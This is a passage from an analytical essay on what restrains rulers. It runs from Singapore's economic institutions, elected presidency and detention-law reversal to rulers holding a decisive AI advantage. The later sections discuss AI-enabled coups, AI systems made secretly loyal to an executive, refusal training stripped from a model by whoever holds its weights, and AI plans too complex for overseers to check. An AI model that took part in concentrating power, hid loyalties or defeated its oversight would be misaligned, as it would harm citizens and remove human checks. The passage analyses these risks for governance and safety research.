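Goh Keng Swee, who had a doctorate from the London School of Economics, shaped economic policy for most of Singapore's first 25 years of self-government. He was finance minister for much of the 1960s and later deputy prime minister. He turned a swamp at Jurong into an industrial estate and courted foreign manufacturers when many newly independent countries distrusted them.

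Goh also prevented the government from paying its bills by printing money. When Singapore issued its own currency in 1967, he chose a currency board, the arrangement that Suharto later considered for Indonesia. Goh was both an economist who supported this rule and a minister bound by it, so there was no separate ruler for him to restrain, unless he and Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew disagreed in private.

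The Monetary Authority of Singapore, founded in 1971, gradually took over the work of a central bank. Its chairman has usually been a minister. Goh held the post in the early 1980s, and Gan Kim Yong, a deputy prime minister, took it in 2024. This arrangement gives the bank little independence from the cabinet, yet inflation has averaged about 2% a year since the early 1980s. Turkey had far higher inflation even though its central bank scored high on legal independence.

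### The anti-corruption bureau

The Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau reports to the prime minister. The British founded it in 1952, after police officers helped steal a shipment of opium. It has since investigated several senior members of the PAP.

In November 1986 the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau questioned Teh Cheang Wan, the minister for national development, about bribes from property developers. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew had approved the investigation and refused to see Teh until it was over. Teh killed himself that December and left Lee a letter accepting responsibility.

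In July 2023 the bureau arrested the transport minister, S. Iswaran. Its director had first asked Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong, Lee Kuan Yew's son, to agree to a formal investigation, which he did within a day. Iswaran later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and to accepting gifts, including flights and tickets, from businessmen he dealt with as a minister. In October 2024 a judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison, although prosecutors had asked for no more than seven.

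These cases show that the bureau can bring down a minister. They are much weaker evidence that it constrains the prime minister, who agreed to both investigations. A leader who relies on a reputation for clean government has good reason to want corrupt ministers caught, and a bureau that reports to the leader also helps the leader control colleagues.

Refusing might have been risky, particularly in 2023, when a leak could have badly damaged the party. But neither prime minister is known to have wanted to refuse. The closest thing to a test involving the top leaders came in 1996, over discounts a property company had given both Lees on flats. Goh Chok Tong, then prime minister, had the finance minister look into the discounts. The finance minister, who sat in cabinet with both Lees, found nothing improper.

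### A second key to the reserves

The elected presidency is Singapore's clearest attempt to bind its own government. Lee Kuan Yew first raised the idea at a public forum in April 1984, according to the National Library Board (2004). The PAP had held every seat in parliament until it lost one in 1981, and it lost another in December 1984.

Lee feared what he called a "freak election", in which voters would elect an unworthy party. Tan and George (2023), in *Why Singapore’s next elected President should be one of its last*, argue that this was almost his only concern when he designed the elected presidency. According to *Mandates Majorities and the Legitimacy of the Elected President* (2023), nothing would have stopped such a party from spending the country's foreign reserves and appointing its own people to the top of the civil service.

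Singapore's president had been a ceremonial figure appointed by parliament. Under a constitutional amendment of January 1991, voters would elect the president, who could block the government from spending reserves saved by earlier governments. The president could also block the appointment of certain officials, including judges, military chiefs and the heads of the bodies that manage the reserves. Only the government can propose such spending or appointments.

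A government may freely spend whatever it has saved since the last election. After the next election, even if the same party wins, any money left over becomes past reserves, and the president has to agree before anyone spends it.

The president must consult a council of advisers on a veto, which is final if most of them support it. Otherwise, parliament can override it with a two-thirds majority, currently 65 of the 97 elected members. The PAP has 22 more seats than it needs, while a new government with a narrow majority of, say, 52 seats would be 13 short. The veto would therefore constrain an inexperienced rival far more than the PAP, which created it.

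Lee had handed the post of prime minister to Goh Chok Tong weeks before parliament passed the amendment, though he stayed in the cabinet. The presidency was mainly a way to bind future governments, but the PAP expected to form those governments for some time, and it soon had to deal with a president who took the job seriously.

### President Ong asks what he is guarding

Ong Teng Cheong came into conflict with the government despite his long ties to it. He had been a PAP politician for two decades and a deputy prime minister, and he won the first presidential election in 1993 with the government's support. He then asked for a list of the reserves he was supposed to protect.

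President Ong said it took three years to get a list of the reserves he was responsible for protecting. "You've got to tell me what I'm supposed to protect," he said in an interview reprinted in The Online Citizen's *President Ong’s interview with AsiaWeek revisited* (2009). The government eventually gave him a list of its properties, but it was incomplete. He also said he learned from a newspaper that the government planned to sell the Post Office Savings Bank, whose reserves he was responsible for protecting.

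Ong made his complaints public in July 1999, at a press conference where he announced that he would not run again. He said the accountant-general had told him it would take 52 man-years to list the government's physical assets. The finance minister, Richard Hu, disputed this in parliament a month later. In *Issues Raised by President Ong Teng Cheong*, Hu (1999) said that Ong's office had asked for the list in June 1996 and received it within two months. He said the estimate was 56 man-years and was for valuing some 50,000 parcels of land.

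Hu cites minutes and letters for his dates, and Ong probably confused listing the assets with valuing them. But Hu's chronology of the property list begins in 1996, so it doesn't show what Ong had asked for in his first three years. Either way, Ong was halfway through his six-year term as guardian of the reserves before he had a list of the land and buildings in them.

Ong held out over money once. In late 1996 the board that runs the national pension fund planned to spend S$27 million on equipment and other capital items, against a surplus of S$23 million. Ong's advisers thought the S$4 million shortfall would have to come from past reserves, because an election was due. The board replied that it had already deducted S$11 million from the surplus for wear and tear on its assets, which was not a cash payment. Adding that back left S$7 million to spare (23 + 11 − 27).

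Ong worried that a reckless government could disguise lavish spending as investment, and he withheld his approval. He relented in January 1997, after the prime minister wrote to him explaining the safeguards, though he said they did not fully answer his concern. The government thought his objection was mistaken but said such differences were healthy.

The cabinet also decided in April 1999 that it would not support Ong for a second term. Goh told the same sitting of parliament that the only reason was Ong's health. Ong had lymphoma, but he said his doctors had found him in complete remission. He died of the disease in February 2002, more than three years before a second term would have ended, so the cabinet's concern was reasonable, though also convenient. S. R. Nathan took over without an election, and on his first day the Government of Singapore promised to give him no cause to use his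 veto.

### Changing the lock

Ong's most consequential defeat was over the protection of his own powers. Article 5(2A), part of the 1991 amendment, would have required the government to win two-thirds of the vote in a referendum to weaken the presidency against the president's wishes. But the government never brought it into force. When the government proposed to narrow another of the president's vetoes, Ong believed he could block the change. He agreed to let a special tribunal decide, and in 1995 its three judges ruled that he could not.

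The PAP could therefore keep changing the rules for the office with its ordinary majority in parliament. It had won 61% of the vote in 1991, so it might well have lost a referendum.

The Government of Singapore's *Review of Specific Aspects of the Elected Presidency* (2016) defends the delay on the grounds that no other country has such an institution and that mistakes would have been almost impossible to correct after the clause took effect. *Written Answer by Senior Minister of State for Law, Indranee Rajah* gives an earlier, more practical explanation: health spending was likely to triple between 2011 and 2020, and the government might need to change how it used the income from its reserves.

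Ong had also been concerned about that income. The interest and dividends from past reserves counted as new money, so the government could spend them without asking him. He and his advisers proposed locking away half. In 2001 parliament did roughly that, which suggests he had some influence after he left. Since 2008 the government has been able to spend up to half of what it expects the reserves to earn over the long run, including gains in the value of investments. The president has to agree to the expected rate of return.

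Other changes reduced the president's control. The Singapore Democratic Party's *Chopping and changing the president's powers* (2011) complains that a 2004 law let the government move reserves to state companies and public boards without the president's approval. The party opposes the PAP, and it leaves out that the money was supposed to stay protected after the transfer.

In 2016 the government tightened the rules again. Candidates from business now had to have run a company with S$500 million in shareholders' equity, rather than S$100 million in paid-up capital. The government argued that the old threshold was out of date because only 158 companies had met it in 1993 and many more did by 2016. It also enlarged the council of advisers from six members to eight, three of them chosen by the president, and let parliament override more kinds of presidential veto.

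Another new rule reserves a presidential election for a racial group that has not held the office for five terms, as ConstitutionNet's *Singapore’s Constitutional Commission* explains. The government reserved the 2017 election for Malay candidates, which kept out Tan Cheng Bock, a former PAP politician who had lost to the government's preferred candidate by less than one percentage point in 2011. Halimah Yacob, until then the speaker of parliament, became president without a vote.

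Tan and George see these changes as the PAP's response to discovering that many voters wanted a president to check the PAP itself. That seems right, though a real commitment to minority representation may also have played a part. Presidential elections can still be contested. Tharman Shanmugaratnam won a contested one in 2023 with about 70% of the vote, and his term runs until 2029. He had chaired the Monetary Authority until that summer and had been finance minister for eight years, so he already understood the reserves.

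### When the government asked for the money

Presidents have approved every known request to use past reserves.

| Years | Purpose | President | Amount approved | Amount used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | Guarantee of all bank deposits | Nathan | S$150 billion | None |
| 2009 | Wage subsidies and help with business loans in the financial crisis | Nathan | S$4.9 billion | About S$4 billion |
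| 2020–2022 | Response to the COVID-19 pandemic | Halimah | Up to S$69 billion | About S$40 billion |

These were real emergencies, and a strict guardian might have approved every drawing. The veto may also have discouraged ministers from asking at other times, but no one outside the government can tell. The government does not publish the total size of the reserves because, it says, secrecy helps defend the currency against speculators. If a president and a government disagreed over a drawing, voters would have to judge the dispute without knowing how much was left.

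In 2011 the government returned the money it had drawn from the reserves in 2009, although no law required it to. This is good evidence that its leaders wanted to preserve the reserves, which means the president's veto over withdrawals was protecting money they had little wish to waste.

### Seven weeks to reverse a court

The government reacted very differently when judges tried to limit powers it was using. In May and June 1987 the security police arrested 22 people, including lawyers, Catholic social workers and members of a theatre group, and accused them of a Marxist conspiracy. The Internal Security Act allowed the government to hold them without trial for up to two years at a time.

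The government released most of the detainees within months. In April 1988, nine of them issued a statement denying the conspiracy and saying that officers had mistreated them. The next day, the government re-arrested the eight who were still in the country.

Four of them appealed, and the Singapore Court of Appeal ordered their release on 8 December 1988 in *Chng Suan Tze v Minister of Home Affairs*. The immediate reason was technical. The law required the president, who acted on the cabinet's advice, to be satisfied that each detention was necessary, and the government had not properly proved that he was. But the judges also wrote that "all power has legal limits". They said a court could check whether a detention was really about national security, though it could not decide what national security required.

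The government re-arrested one of the four, the lawyer Teo Soh Lung, as soon as she was released. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Teo Soh Lung v Minister of Home Affairs and Others* (1990) records that ministers introduced bills to amend the constitution and the security law eight days after the earlier ruling. Parliament passed them on 25 January 1989. The new law restored the law on judicial review as it stood in July 1971 and limited review to questions of procedure. It also applied to cases already under way, including Teo's, which she lost.

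The override cost (C) was evidently low. The PAP held 80 of the 81 elected seats, so it could easily amend the constitution. The economy grew by about 10% that year, and foreign companies had little reason to leave over the detention of theatre directors while the courts still enforced the companies' contracts.

Ministers did offer a substitute. *Trends in Constitutional Interpretation* (1997) recounts that they said the answer to possible abuse had to be political. They gave the new elected president the power to order a detainee's release when an advisory board recommends it but the cabinet disagrees. The article questions whether this is much of a check, because fewer than 400 people were then eligible to be president and most were likely to favour the establishment.

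Judges still hold that state power has legal limits. The Court of Appeal repeated this principle in 2015, according to Conventus Law (2016), when it freed an alleged football match-fixer whom the government had detained under a different law. The police arrested him again within a week. In 2018 parliament made the minister's decisions under that law final.

Jothie Rajah's *Authoritarian Rule of Law* (2012) argues that Singapore combines strict legal procedure with illiberal laws. The 1989 reversal fits this description closely. The government introduced a bill, debated it, won the required majority and then obeyed the amended law.

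### Why the PAP governed well with few limits

Dependence on foreign investors explains part of the record. Multinational companies built most of Singapore's export industry and could have built their next factories elsewhere. They cared about corruption, inflation and property rights, the areas where the PAP has been most careful. They also noticed the dispute with Ong. Goh told parliament that a Hong Kong risk consultancy had marked Singapore down after the president's complaints. But investors' interests don't extend to the rights of detainees, and Singapore now has enormous reserves, so it needs their goodwill less than it did in 1965.

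The PAP also selects its leaders carefully, recruiting successful officials, officers and professionals and paying ministers more than almost any other government does. This mostly produces leaders who already agree with its policies, so it lowers the gain from overriding experts (G) without making an override harder. Senior colleagues did have some power. Ong recalled that Lee's first choice as his successor was Tony Tan, but the younger ministers chose Goh Chok Tong and Lee accepted their decision. Selection also has limits, because the party could not predict how Ong, one of its most loyal members, would behave as president, an office with a fixed term.

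Singapore's small size lowers G further. The country imports nearly all its food and fuel, so if the government let the currency fall, shop prices would soon rise. It would therefore gain little from surprise inflation. The government also says that it has no natural resources or hinterland to fall back on if it loses the reserves. But size alone can't be the explanation, because Nauru, a much smaller island, earned a fortune from phosphate and squandered most of it.

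The legal scholar Mark Tushnet (2013) argued that when a dominant party restrains itself, its leaders must be committed, to some degree, to civil liberties for their own sake. Self-interest cannot explain the restraint, in his view, because a party that controls the whole constitutional system has no way to assure people that it will keep its word. He called this kind of rule *Authoritarian Constitutionalism* (2015) and used Singapore as his main example. *Is Singapore an Authoritarian Constitutional Regime?* (2020) rejects the label as inaccurate.

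Tushnet is right that the PAP could remove most formal limits, as it did in 1989. But leaders who are not bound by a promise may hold back because they would gain little by doing otherwise, as well as out of conviction. The PAP would probably gain little from inflation or corruption in Singapore. Conviction is a more persuasive explanation for its restraint with the reserves, because it could have won votes by spending more and usually chose not to. The treatment of Teo Soh Lung suggests little commitment to civil liberties.

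Lee wanted the president to have a veto because he did not trust a government formed by another party to share his own party's convictions. No other party has yet governed Singapore, so the veto has never been tested against the kind of government he designed it to stop.

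## Does a ruler with a decisive AI advantage still need anyone's trust?

Suharto dropped his currency board because the IMF could stop lending to him, and Pinochet left the presidency after the other commanders refused to help him stay. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, lenders to cover deficits and experts to inform them. In most of the earlier cases, the override cost (C) came from the risk that one of these groups would refuse.

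Advanced AI might remove that risk. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that power is spread through society today because even dictators rely on many people, and that AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace those people. They mean AI that is better than the top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, along with robots that can do soldiers' work.

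A country, company or person with such systems might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get its way against all rivals and keep that position.

### Replacing soldiers, workers and lenders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a military might come to depend on such systems. During a confrontation with a rival power, officials hurriedly buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

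A leader planning a coup might not need to control the whole army this way, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Strikes would matter less if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Once in power, the leader could replace even the people who had helped.

Lenders could lose their influence too. Once the English Crown had accepted limits on its power after 1688, it could borrow far more and, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, much more cheaply. A ruler who earned enough from AI would not need to accept limits in exchange for loans.

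Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, reports that leaders who can rely on revenue from natural resources, such as oil and minerals, without raising taxes much are especially likely to shrink the group whose support they need. Data centres that earned a great deal and employed few people might tempt a ruler to do the same.

But data centres also need chips, electricity and repairs. Until machines can provide all of these, the people and countries that supply them could still withhold them. The ruler's dependence would shrink to these few suppliers before it disappeared.

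### Myerson's captains become optional

In Myerson's model, described under the first position, a leader wins power by recruiting captains and can recruit enough of them only by creating a court that could depose him.

Myerson does not consider machines, so the following is an extension of his example and not one of his results. Suppose machines give the ruler a 95% chance of beating any challenger, however many captains turn up. With Myerson's figures, including revenue of 90 a year, the value of being ruler is:

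value = (90 − pay to captains) / (0.05 + 0.2 × chance of losing a battle)

A ruler who pays nobody gets 90 / 0.06 = 1,500. Captains would now fight for about 1.3 a year each, because they would probably win. Paying 30 of them would reduce the ruler's value to about 840 without improving the chance of victory. The ruler always does better by paying no one, so no captain has reason to believe a promise of payment.

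With these machines the leader also has no reason to create a court, and one that already existed would struggle to remove him.

The result is less stark if people can still improve the ruler's chance of winning. Suppose the ruler might win with machines alone, but a group of supporters could make victory certain, and they would all desert if the ruler cheated any of them. The ruler would keep paying them only as long as certainty was worth the expense.

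| Chance of winning with machines alone | Value of ruling without supporters | Most the ruler would pay supporters each year for certain victory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 360 | 72 |
| 50% | 600 | 60 |
| 95% | 1,500 | 15 |
| 99% | About 1,730 | About 3.5 |

Supporters keep most of their bargaining power when the machines have only a 50% chance of winning, but lose it quickly as that chance approaches 100%. People who rely on the ruler needing them could therefore feel safe until quite late.

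Myerson briefly mentions a ruler who loses nothing by cheating supporters, but dismisses the case as trivial because nobody would have helped such a person win power. AI makes the case matter, because a leader could win power with the help of people he needs at the time and later replace them with AI. Engineers, investors and officers who foresaw this would have good reason to demand protection before the AI was ready. But they may not foresee it, or each may expect to be among the few the leader keeps.

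### Able advisers with nowhere to defect to

Autocrats have often had to choose between able experts and loyal ones, because a well-informed adviser can better judge when betrayal would benefit them. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators almost as a rule end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates, and that the organisations meant to inform dictators often misinform them.

An AI adviser with no aims of its own would have nothing to gain from a new regime, so the ruler could appoint the most competent one without having to trade off loyalty against ability.

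Human experts would lose much of their influence over a ruler with a reliable AI system. A dictator who could not follow the economic team's figures could ask it to explain every line and suggest alternatives. Suharto had to find a foreign economist to argue for the currency board, but a ruler with AI could get a competent plan for almost any policy in minutes.

Better advice might also keep dictators in power longer. In 1982 Argentina's military junta, under General Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands. Britain defeated it, Galtieri lost his position, and the regime soon collapsed. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, count the invasion among decisions that were close to unforced errors, along with Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to mass famine. Fewer such errors would spare many lives, but would also make it rarer for dictatorships to end through their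 own mistakes.

All this assumes that the AI has no aims of its own and isn't secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought warns that a company's chief executive could order AI systems to build successors that are secretly loyal to the executive, and that those successors could pass the loyalty on to later systems, eventually including the military's. A president who relied on such systems would again face the problem of disloyal advisers, and would still have to trust the handful of people who built the AI.

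### Promises made before the advantage arrives

A future holder of a decisive advantage could promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could make such a promise to its rivals. They worry that a country might start a preventive war if it expected American AI to threaten its survival. Their analysis also applies to a leader's promises to their own citizens, although citizens usually can't threaten a war.

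One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to hurt the promiser today may be trivial once the advantage arrives. For example, a $1 trillion fine is about 3% of a year's output in a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3% if AI makes that economy ten times larger.

A damaged reputation may also matter less. Countries usually keep promises to one another partly because they will have to deal with one another again. A country that no longer needed trade, allies or loans could ignore other countries' anger. Its own voters might not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary if they benefited from it.

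Patell and Guest do not think the cost of overriding experts (C) would fall to zero, since ruling the world as a tyrant may be less attractive than becoming rich and admired. But they doubt that the remaining cost would be enough to restrain the ruler. In a currency crisis, a ruler's gain from overriding experts (G) often rises along with the cost, whereas a decisive AI advantage would raise the gain and lower the cost.

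They call the other difficulty the type shift problem. A leader who sincerely promises restraint may want something else after gaining overwhelming power, or may leave office. Brazil's central bank directors had fixed terms under one president but were out of office within a week of the next president's inauguration.

Suppose a rival would lose 10 by fighting a war now and 100 if the leader later used its advantage against it. If no penalty would stop an aggressive leader, the rival does better to fight now whenever it thinks a restrained leader has more than a 10% chance of turning aggressive. If the later loss is 1,000, the threshold falls to 1%.

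### Why paying in advance proves nothing

A government might try to prove its good intentions by giving up something valuable, which economists and political scientists call a costly signal. The signal works when only the sincere are willing to make the sacrifice. For instance, a difficult degree gives employers some evidence that a graduate doesn't hate studying, because a student who does may not think the degree is worth the effort.

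When the advantage is decisive, an aggressive government has a stronger incentive than a restrained one to reassure its rival. Suppose a war now would cost the leading country 10, and exploiting the advantage later would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. Either government can spend money now to convince the rival not to attack.

- **A restrained government** would spend at most 10, because beyond that it would prefer the war.
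- **An aggressive government** would spend up to 110. Peace saves it the 10 that a war would cost and lets it collect the 100 later.

The aggressive government can therefore afford any payment that the restrained one can, so seeing the money spent doesn't help a rival tell which of the two it faces. An aggressive government can pay, wait and then use its advantage anyway.

A cost works better if the country bears it only when it breaks its promise. If the penalty in this example is at least 100, even the aggressive government gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, so the rival no longer needs to know what kind of government it faces. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost this way, using a classification from Quek (2021).

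| Kind of cost | Example | When the country bears it | Can it restrain an aggressive government? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | The expense of mobilising troops | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment | The upkeep of a foreign base | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tied hands | A reputation lost by breaking a public promise | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |
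| Reducible | A deposit returned for good behaviour | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Yes, if the cost exceeds the gain |

The same condition protected the central banker in the first position's worked example, where an override cost of 1 was enough in an ordinary year. Here the gain might be control over every other country, and it is hard to think of a deposit large enough to outweigh that. Some proposals therefore try to make abuse impossible instead of just expensive.

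### Reasons to doubt the scenario

A decisive advantage over other countries may never arrive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume one for the sake of argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they set out demanding conditions for it. Military capability would have to advance too quickly for rivals to keep up, and the new systems would have to undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rivals who saw early where a project was heading could also interfere before it succeeded.

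An advantage might also be temporary. A country that expected its rivals to catch up in ten years would still have to care about its reputation, because it would need their cooperation again. A promise of restraint would only have to hold for those ten years.

These points are more reassuring for foreign governments than for the leader's own citizens. A rival's nuclear missiles may stop a leader from attacking that rival, but they don't protect a dissident in the leader's capital. Seizing power at home may also require much less than defeating every other country. Katzke and Futerman themselves argue that AI powerful enough to give a state a decisive military advantage would give its controllers unprecedented power inside that state.

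Uncertainty can also make weak promises useful. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined risk is 12.5%, just above the 10% at which the rival in the earlier example would fight. A promise that lowered the chance of abuse to one in three would reduce the combined risk to about 8%, which might prevent a war. The promise would work by changing what the rival believes, and the United States might still break it later.

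AI systems might refuse to help the ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect them to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people will want AI in government and the military to obey the law. Refusal by AI systems could even be more effective than refusal by soldiers, because thousands of copies of one system would probably all refuse the same order, whereas Myerson's captains had to find out what the others would do.

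They would probably all obey the same order too, so whether any of them refused would depend on who controls their training. Patell and Guest note that developers still can't make AI systems refuse reliably, and that users have often got around their restrictions. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can also cheaply remove much of the training that makes it refuse. When Chile's comptroller refused to approve Pinochet's decree, Pinochet had to find a replacement who would, but a ruler with the weights could retrain the system that had refused.

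### Would a ruler with nothing to fear behave better?

Some people think a ruler who no longer needed anyone would still treat people well. Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it debate this in *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong.

Herd argues that most people are basically good when their circumstances are good. He thinks past rulers were worse because they had to compete for power and could lose everything. In his view, a ruler with secure power and a loyal superintelligent AI would have nothing to fear, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and could ask for the truth at any time. Herd expects such a person to become better over the years. He puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at between 1% and 10%, and would prefer that nobody build such AI until there are better plans. He argues that concentrated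 power is less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons.

Part of this argument fits Egorov and Sonin's model, in which rulers who fear losing power choose loyal officials over competent ones. Egorov and Sonin also note that repression in Spain had fallen steeply before Francisco Franco's reforms of 1957–59 brought competent officials into the government. A ruler with less to fear might well appoint more competent officials and so make fewer terrible mistakes.

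But competent rule can still be cruel, and the best historical comparison is evidence against Herd's view. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Bueno de Mesquita treats this as a natural experiment because the same man ruled both places. Leopold backed policies that improved living conditions in Belgium, where he needed broad support, but ran a brutal tyranny in the Congo, where he needed only a small group of supporters.

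Racism probably played a part in how Leopold ruled the Congo, but Bueno de Mesquita doubts that it was the main cause, because Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, later ruled the country in a similar way. Mobutu held power for more than 30 years, stole billions of dollars and bankrupted the country, according to The Globalist's *Dateline Congo*. The article adds that the Belgian ministers who took over from Leopold governed the Congo badly, but much better than he had. They were also colonial rulers, but unlike Leopold they answered to a parliament.

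Leopold treated Belgians better than he treated the Congolese, and the largest difference between his two governments was how much he needed the people he ruled. Fear does not explain the better treatment very well, because Belgium faced no serious foreign threat during his reign. Herd treats the end of fear as the important change, but a decisive AI advantage would also end a ruler's need for other people.

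Bueno de Mesquita also finds that autocrats are most likely to lose power in their first two years. During this time they have reason to govern more like democrats, and those who survive are then "liberated" to do as they like. His theory predicts that their conduct will then get worse, whereas it should get better if security usually improved rulers. He names Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping as exceptions who cared about the public good, and thinks Mao and Fidel Castro wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how to do it.

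Herd could reply that good AI advice would have corrected Mao's ideas, and that no ruler in history has been truly secure. Leopold also wanted to get rich from the Congo, while a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to exploit anyone. cousin_it answers that people whose labour isn't needed can still be treated terribly, as Native Americans were by the early United States. The example is imperfect because settlers wanted their land, but several rulers with powerful AI might also compete for land, energy and materials, and those who spent the most on their subjects could fall behind.

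Herd's hopes also depend on an honest adviser, and the ruler would choose the adviser. cousin_it expects rulers to want agreement from an AI, as they have always wanted it from people. A secure ruler could safely hear the truth but might still prefer flattery.

We can't tell from history what a completely secure ruler would do, but the evidence suggests it would depend heavily on who the ruler was. Egorov and Sonin cite Jones and Olken (2005), which used the unexpected deaths of leaders to measure how much individual leaders matter and found that they do the most harm in unconstrained autocracies. Even if Herd's estimate is right, up to one in ten such rulers would be horrible, and nobody could remove them.

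A kind ruler would not be constrained either, because G would be zero. The ruler's subjects might live well for decades and still have no protection if the ruler or a successor changed course.

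## Ways to bind the holder of an AI advantage

If nobody can restrain a ruler who already has a decisive AI advantage, people who want protection have to arrange it earlier. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, most of them still sketches. The historical cases suggest four questions to ask about each:

1. Who can dismiss the overseers? Erdoğan removed three central bank governors in under two years.
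2. Who can punish a breach? Pinochet gave up the presidency when commanders with their own forces refused to help him keep it.
3. Can the overseers see what is happening? Singapore's President Ong was halfway through his term before he had a list of the land and buildings he was guarding.
4. Does the arrangement survive a shift in power? Suharto's economists lost influence when high oil prices freed him from lenders.

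### Boards and agencies

The simplest proposal is for the holder to create an expert board and promise to obey it. For example, a president might set up an AI safety agency whose head serves for ten years and can veto dangerous uses of the government's systems. This needs no new technology, but the president could dismiss the head or change the law, as rulers have done with central banks. The agency would depend on legislators, investors or officers to defend it, and they would lose their power over the president as AI replaced them.

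Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, might become a world government in practice. The project would have to decide which written rules its AI follows. The most obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say, including when the rules are unclear or need changing.

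In a private company, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. Forethought would rather have a coalition of democratic governments in charge of the project, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought describes these views as weakly held, and they address only the risk that the project becomes a world government.

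If the coalition gave each person one vote, a country could take control by creating millions of digital citizens. If it gave each country one vote, people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought therefore suggests weighting votes by size and then fixing the weights, though the fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

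Votes would protect the coalition's members only if the members could enforce the results. If one country hosted all the data centres and its army guarded them, the other members would be in the same position as Sudan's civilian leaders, who formally shared power with an army that controlled all the troops. They would be safer if some of them controlled something essential to the project, such as the factories that make its chips. People outside the coalition would have no vote. Forethought says they should receive large benefits and credible reassurances, but a coalition with a decisive advantage would have as much trouble making its promises believable as a single country would.

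### Overseers who cannot follow what they oversee

A board that nobody can dismiss may still fail because it does not understand what it is approving. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains why this is a smaller problem for central banks. In a democracy, the bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers legislators' questions, and politicians can eventually replace the governor. If the minutes are obscure, the other two checks still work. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can tell whether inflation is on target and whether the governor's explanation makes sense.

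Rost then imagines giving a limited role in government to an AI system far more capable than any person. All three checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work. For example, a board asked to approve an AI's 10,000-page plan for reorganising the army couldn't tell from the plan whether the reorganisation would let the president bypass the generals, and the AI's answers to the board's questions would be as hard to check as the plan. The board also wouldn't know when to shut the system down.

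Better tools might help if the AI's reasoning is merely hidden, but not if people could not follow it even with full access. Rost also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job, but a ruler who wanted to deceive the board could order the AI to write a misleading plan.

This problem is less serious for abuses that anyone can recognise. A board does not need to understand an AI's reasoning to notice that the president has arrested the opposition or cancelled an election. Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge the results, and having several AI systems check one another. A board could also have its own AI adviser, but one supplied by the ruler would be of little use.

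### Chips that obey several governments

Another approach is to share control of the chips that AI runs on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been doing, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. For instance, it might block the training of a very large model that had not passed certain safety tests.

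In the version with enforced rules, each major government would hold a secret digital key, and the chips would accept new rules only if all of them had signed. Rules would expire after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old version. If the governments could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the existing ones.

This protects well against dismissal, because no government could remove the others' keys. It resembles the unanimity rule in Chile's junta, except that if a government ignored the others, its chips would stop working. A government could still leave by making chips without the extra processor, but that would take time and give the others a chance to react.

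Majority voting would be easier to use but would protect each country less. If new rules needed 67 of 100 votes, a country would need 34 votes to block, on its own, a rule that slowed down its chips. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto.

Rival governments would have to trust the same hardware for any of this to work. Each might suspect the other of hiding a flaw in the design, so each chip could contain two processors, one from each side, and lock if their results differed. Inspectors would also test finished chips. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Chips might never be able to enforce some rules, because whether a calculation is harmful often depends on how people use the result.

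The most worrying failure would be if one government secretly found a way to free its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any new rules, leaving its rivals bound by the old ones, and the system would help create the dominance it was meant to prevent. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement might be more stable if the chips only reported what they were doing. Any government could then break the agreement quickly, but the others could respond just as quickly.

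They use a simple model to estimate when cheating would pay. Suppose a government values winning an AI race at 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and thinks an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. If p is its chance of winning after cheating first, it gains from cheating when:

1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1

This means p must be above 74%. If the government values winning twice as much as the present balance, the threshold falls to 56%.

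With the original value of 1.5, a government that was 95% sure of winning would keep to the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe at about 30% or more. Shared control is therefore much less likely to bind a government that is already far ahead than rivals who are fairly evenly matched.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

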